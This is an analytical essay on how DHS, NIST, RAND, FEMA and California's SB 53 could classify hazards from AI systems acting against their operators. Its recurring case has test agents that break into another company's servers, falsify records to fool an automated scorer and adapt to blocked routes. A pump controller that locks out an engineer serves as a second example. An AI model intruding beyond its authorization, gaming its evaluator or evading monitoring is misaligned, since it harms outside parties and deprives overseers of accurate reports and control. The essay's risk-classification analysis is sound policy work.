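In April 2024, DHS issued guidelines that divide AI risks to critical infrastructure into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The guidelines were based on risk assessments from the agencies that oversee the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. DHS used the same three groups in a voluntary framework it released later that year, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

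IBM's *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* defines "attacks using AI" as the use of AI to automate, enhance, plan or scale an attack. Nobody used OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or attacked the agents themselves, so the break-in would be a failure of design or implementation. This category is equivalent to the technological one, and an analyst reaches it by the same process of elimination.

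California's legislature drew a similar line in 2025 in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Its findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and the examples include loss of control, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The legislature didn't assign the examples to the two groups, but loss of control fits better with malfunctions. The International AI Safety Report also places it under malfunctions.

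Officials and researchers therefore tend to treat an AI system that escapes control as a kind of failure. Anyone who proposes another label has to show that it would change what analysts or responders do.

### Counting machines as adversaries

In computer security, the label does change what analysts do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal computer systems, and NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from 2012, divides the sources of threats into four types:

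| Type | What it covers | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organizations or states that try to exploit an organization's dependence on computers | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Disasters and infrastructure failures outside the organization's control | Range of effects |

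The type of threat source also affects how analysts estimate likelihood. They typically look at intent, capability and targeting for adversaries, and use historical evidence, data or other factors for everything else. NIST also defines threat shifting (changing behavior in response to defenses) as something adversaries do, so nothing prompts an analyst who has classed a source as structural to ask how it will react to a new defense.

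NIST took its definition of an adversary from the DHS Risk Lexicon, so an AI agent can't be one. For OpenAI, the break-in would presumably be structural, because its own software did something it shouldn't have. For Hugging Face, it might be environmental, since NIST's general description of that type includes accidents and failures beyond the organization's control. NIST even lists bombing under environmental sources. The two companies could therefore classify the same break-in differently, and neither would rate what the agents were trying to do.

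If NIST counted AI agents as adversaries, an analyst could rate the break-in on its existing five-step scales, which run from very low to very high. One plausible set of ratings is:

| Characteristic | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | About 700 agents took part, and they gained full control of a server. |
| Intent | Moderate | They wanted specific information, established a foothold and looked into altering records of their work. |
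| Targeting | High | They studied one company's systems and kept attacking them. |

All three ratings are based on what the agents did. Unlike a rating for range of effects, they also direct attention to what the agents might try next, which is the best reason for widening the definition. NIST allows organizations to tailor its list of sources, so an agency could try the wider definition on its own systems before DHS revised the Lexicon.

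If officials added "machine" to the list of actors in the DHS definition, a pump with a stuck valve would qualify, because the definition covers harmful conduct even without intent. They would have to limit the addition to goal-directed systems that use means their operators have ruled out, or would obviously rule out.

NIST's intent scale is also designed for hostile adversaries. It rates them by how much disruption they seek, from defacing a website to destroying an organization's core mission. The pump controller in Alder County seeks only a lower electricity bill, so it would get the lowest rating or none at all, even if the town lost its water. An analyst who relied on that rating would underestimate a system that causes harm as a side effect.

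Calling such a system an "adversary" also creates a political problem, because a company whose agents attacked someone else could describe itself as the victim, even though it had built the agents, given them their task and decided how closely to watch them. The definition could state that the operator's duties don't change, but the word would still suggest that the operator isn't to blame.

### A category of its own

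Ali Asgary, a professor of disaster and emergency management in Canada, has called for a new class of hazard. His article for The Conversation Canada, reprinted by York University as *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards*, first divides AI hazards into two types. Unintentional hazards come from human error or technological failure, and intentional ones come from people who use AI to do harm or gain something unlawfully.

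Asgary thinks this division "may not be sufficient". He would add a class for AI overtaking human control and decision-making, which he says could start intentionally or unintentionally.

That last point means the new class can overlap with the intentional one. If a criminal removes an agent's safeguards to rob a bank and then can't stop the agent, the event belongs to both. The first two classes depend on how the harm began, while the third depends on how it turned out. The third class also applies only after control has been lost, which is late for a planner who wants to prevent that loss.

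Officials could avoid the overlap if they defined the new category by the source of the harm. They would add a question to the procedure that follows from FEMA's definitions, between the ones about adversaries and accidents: did a goal-directed AI system cause the harm by pursuing an objective in a way its operator had not allowed? The bank robbery would stay in the human-caused category, because the question about adversaries comes before the new one. A controller that misreads a full tank as empty would still be a technological hazard.

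An entry based on the break-in might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Autonomous systems |
| Event | Intrusion by an AI system |
| Description | A goal-directed AI system breaks into another organization's computers without its operator's permission, and no adversary has directed it there. |
| Threshold | Access to one live system |
| Frequency | A minimum, from developers' own disclosures |
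| Harm | No known deaths; cost unknown |

A separate heading would mainly help by prompting every county to ask which AI systems it depends on. Emergency managers often work through a list heading by heading, and someone who reads "technological" will think of dams and chlorine before a pump controller that locks out an engineer. The prompt matters most in the THIRA, where participants can easily overlook a hazard with no local history.

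The number of categories isn't sacred either. In 2016 DHS's policy office asked the RAND Corporation for a new method of comparing homeland security risks. Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018), in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, list the 28 threats and hazards that DHS approved, in seven groups:

- terrorist threats
- cyber threats
- illegal activities
- natural hazards
- health hazards
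- infrastructure hazards
- other

Mass migration, which the SNRA classed as technological in 2015, is now classed as an illegal activity. The infrastructure group's only entry is for technical failures and industrial accidents caused by human error or age. It covers 15 kinds of failure, including burst dams, plane crashes and internet outages.

The break-in doesn't fit obviously into any group, even when there are seven. Willis and colleagues define each cyber threat as an attack by a criminal, hacktivist, terrorist group or nation-state. Their infrastructure entry covers systems that can't perform as designed, for reasons such as poor design or human error. That could include OpenAI's test environment, which failed to isolate the agents, but it doesn't describe the agents' search for a way around the scorer. Adding categories would help only if one of them were defined to include a machine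 that pursues a goal.

The "other" group also shows that a hazard with its own heading can be reclassified. Its only entry is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and typically comes from a nuclear explosion. RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a set of slides on the same project, classifies the pulse as a terrorist threat instead. Entries are easy to move out of "other" because the name doesn't describe what belongs there, which the heading "autonomous systems" would at least do.

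A new category would still be hard to apply when investigators don't know who directed an agent. The intruder that Perplexity blocked in December 2026 could be a criminal's tool or a legitimate agent doing something its operator didn't intend, and officials might have to reclassify such a case months later. The category would also start with few entries and poor data, which could make the hazard look minor.

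### A cross-cutting entry

Assessors could list AI systems in the SNRA's cross-cutting table without deciding which category they belong to. The 2015 team used the table for blackouts and city fires, which other events can cause.

AI systems would fit for a slightly different reason. A blackout often follows a hurricane, but an AI system acting against its operator is more likely to cause other events on the list than to result from them. It could open a dam's gates, release a chemical or cut off power. The definition would have to cover causes as well as effects, and the risk of double counting is the same for both.

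NIST's guidance supports separating an event from its source. In its example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. A goal-directed AI system could be a sixth source of the same event.

The entry for the break-in could read: "This entry covers an AI system acting outside its operator's authority. It includes stolen data and credentials. Any dam failure, chemical release or blackout the system causes is counted under the entry for that event, with the cause noted." Hugging Face's losses would appear in the cross-cutting table, since no existing entry covers them.

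The note about cause could be useful by itself. The SNRA's best estimate for fatal chemical releases is 1.6 a year, or 16 in a decade. If AI systems started two of the next 16, the chemical entry would still show 16, "of which two involved an AI system", and the cross-cutting entry would refer to the same two without adding them to the total. Officials could see AI's share of each hazard and whether it was growing.

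Accident investigators would have to check every time whether an AI system had acted against its operators, even when a broken valve seems to explain the accident. They would also need the system's records. At first, a low figure for such accidents might mean only that nobody had checked.

The larger drawback is that cross-cutting hazards are left out of the main numerical comparison, so officials who use it to decide what to fund might overlook them. RAND's method for DHS would be stricter. It excludes anything that only changes people's exposure to other hazards, with climate change given as an example. An entry that treated AI only as something that makes dams and chemical plants more dangerous would probably be excluded, but one that also described direct harm, such as the break-in, could be included. The RAND method also accepts persistent phenomena, so it wouldn't exclude a loss of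 control for having no clear end, as the SNRA's rules might.

### Separate attributes

The other three options give each hazard a single label. Analysts could instead record the facts the label is meant to summarize: who or what acts, whether it intends harm, and whether it adapts to defenses.

| Event | What acts | Does it intend harm? | Does it adapt to defenses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corroded valve leaks chlorine | A device | No | No |
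| Somebody opens the valve to hurt people | A person | Yes | Yes |
| Migrants cross at a new place after guards close the old one | People | No | Yes |
| Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic | Bacteria | No | Yes, over generations |
| A controller misreads a full tank as empty | An AI system | No | No |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | AI systems | Apparently not, though the intrusion was deliberate | Yes, within a single task |

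The last row is the worked entry for the break-in. An analyst can learn from it, but not from the label "technological", that accident records will be a poor guide and that blocking one route may send the agents to another. Both AI rows would be technological under FEMA's definitions, but they differ in the respect that matters for estimating risk.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks drawn from published work, uses parts of this approach. It records which entity causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and when it occurs relative to the system's deployment. An AI system can be the entity, so it doesn't have to be classed as an adversary or a broken part. But the timing column would help little with the break-in, which happened during a test and still harmed a real company, and none of the three columns records adaptation.

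The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (SEI 2010) sorted cyber risks first by what goes wrong and then by intent. Its classes are actions of people, failures of systems and technology, failed internal processes, and external events. Deliberate acts, inadvertent acts and failures to act all come under people, so sabotage and a typing error are in the same class. This makes it easy to find the person involved, but it puts AI agents under software failures and provides no way to record that they acted deliberately.

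The RAND team came closest to using attributes in a national assessment, describing all 28 threats and hazards with the same ten. Seven concern consequences, such as deaths, economic damage and disruption of essential government functions. The other three are frequency, predictability and precision.

Precision shows how a common attribute can accommodate a poorly understood hazard. Analysts count the factors of ten between the low and high estimates of yearly deaths, injuries and economic damage, and add the three counts. A total of up to two means high precision, three or four means medium, and five or six means low. Suppose AI intrusions cause no deaths or injuries, and cost between $1 million and $1 billion a year. The cost range covers three factors of ten, so the rating would be medium. If nobody could estimate the cost, the rating would be low, but the hazard would stay on the list.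 The team listed the impacts of many cyber threats as unknown.

RAND's attributes describe the harm and how well analysts understand it, not how the source behaves, so DHS would have to add a column for adaptation. Recording how quickly the source adapts would be more useful than a yes or no, since bacteria adapt far more slowly than AI agents. For an AI system, analysts could measure this by blocking one route in a test and timing how long the system takes to find another.

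### Does describing hazards this way help people rank them?

RAND tested a related method on members of the public. In three workshops in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, 26 people ranked ten hazards, including earthquakes, oil spills and cyberattacks. They worked from standard descriptions, discussed their rankings as a group and then ranked the hazards again.

The participants' rankings became more alike. In Pittsburgh, the average correlation between participants' rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. In the two Los Angeles sessions, it rose from 0.44 to 0.54 and from 0.15 to 0.54.

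A separate online survey of 528 people ranked cyberattacks as a greater concern than the workshops did, with an average rank of 5.0 compared with 9.2, where 1 is the greatest concern. The workshop rankings followed average yearly deaths much more closely, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.35 in the survey. RAND concluded that survey respondents used less of the information and worried more about hazards that people cause.

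This is encouraging for a system of attributes, but it isn't a direct test. The survey respondents also received a summary and a table of data, so the difference may come from the five or six hours that workshop participants spent on the task, or from pressure to agree with the group. The workshops were small, and their participants were not a representative sample. Adaptation was not among the 17 attributes that RAND compared with the rankings, so the results don't show whether people would pay attention to it.

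Classifying by attributes also has drawbacks. Four kinds of actor (nature, devices, people and AI systems) and two yes-or-no questions produce 16 combinations, most of which an emergency manager would never need. Analysts must also use judgment, and Willis and colleagues acknowledged that their summaries involved "considerable subjective input". A grant rule or a directive about who leads a response needs a clear condition, so someone would still have to decide which combinations meet it. If officials dropped the old categories altogether, they could no longer compare new totals with those from 2011 and 2015.

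Officials could keep the existing categories and add a column for adaptation, so the break-in could be listed as "technological, adapts quickly". They wouldn't have to rewrite any definitions, though some readers would still look only at the word "technological".

### California's test for a reportable incident

California's SB 53 puts something like attributes into law. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also file reports.

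The law's criteria are what a model did, what harm followed and whether people were supervising it. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable, material risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incidents covered include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

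The reference to a human avoids the question of whether a machine can commit a crime. It doesn't entirely avoid the question of intent, because murder and theft normally depend on what the person meant to do, so a lawyer would have to imagine a human with the model's aims. Cyberattacks are simpler because the law counts them without requiring a human attacker or a comparison to one, whereas the SNRA's analysts didn't count cyberattacks without a human attacker.

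The reporting duty is narrower than the definition of risk. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and this leads to injury or death | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, the known losses are far too small |
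| Loss of control of a model causes injury or death | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last kind excludes deception in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But the falsified records that METR found seem to have been meant to fool the automated scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether that subverts the developer's monitoring. So if a developer lost track of hundreds of agents for days and they broke into another company, it could still have a reasonable argument that the law didn't require a report.

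The dollar threshold also excludes some large losses. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. A repeat of the 2010 Flash Crash, with AI agents doing the trading, could reduce share values by $1 trillion without meeting the property-damage threshold.

SB 53 gives an emergency management agency a regular source of information about AI systems that act against their developers, however those systems are classified. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default. The office must publish anonymized totals every year, starting in January 2027. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office can pass them to the federal government or to other state agencies. A county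 like Alder would probably see only the totals, from which it might learn how many incidents the state had reviewed but not whether any involved a controller like its own.
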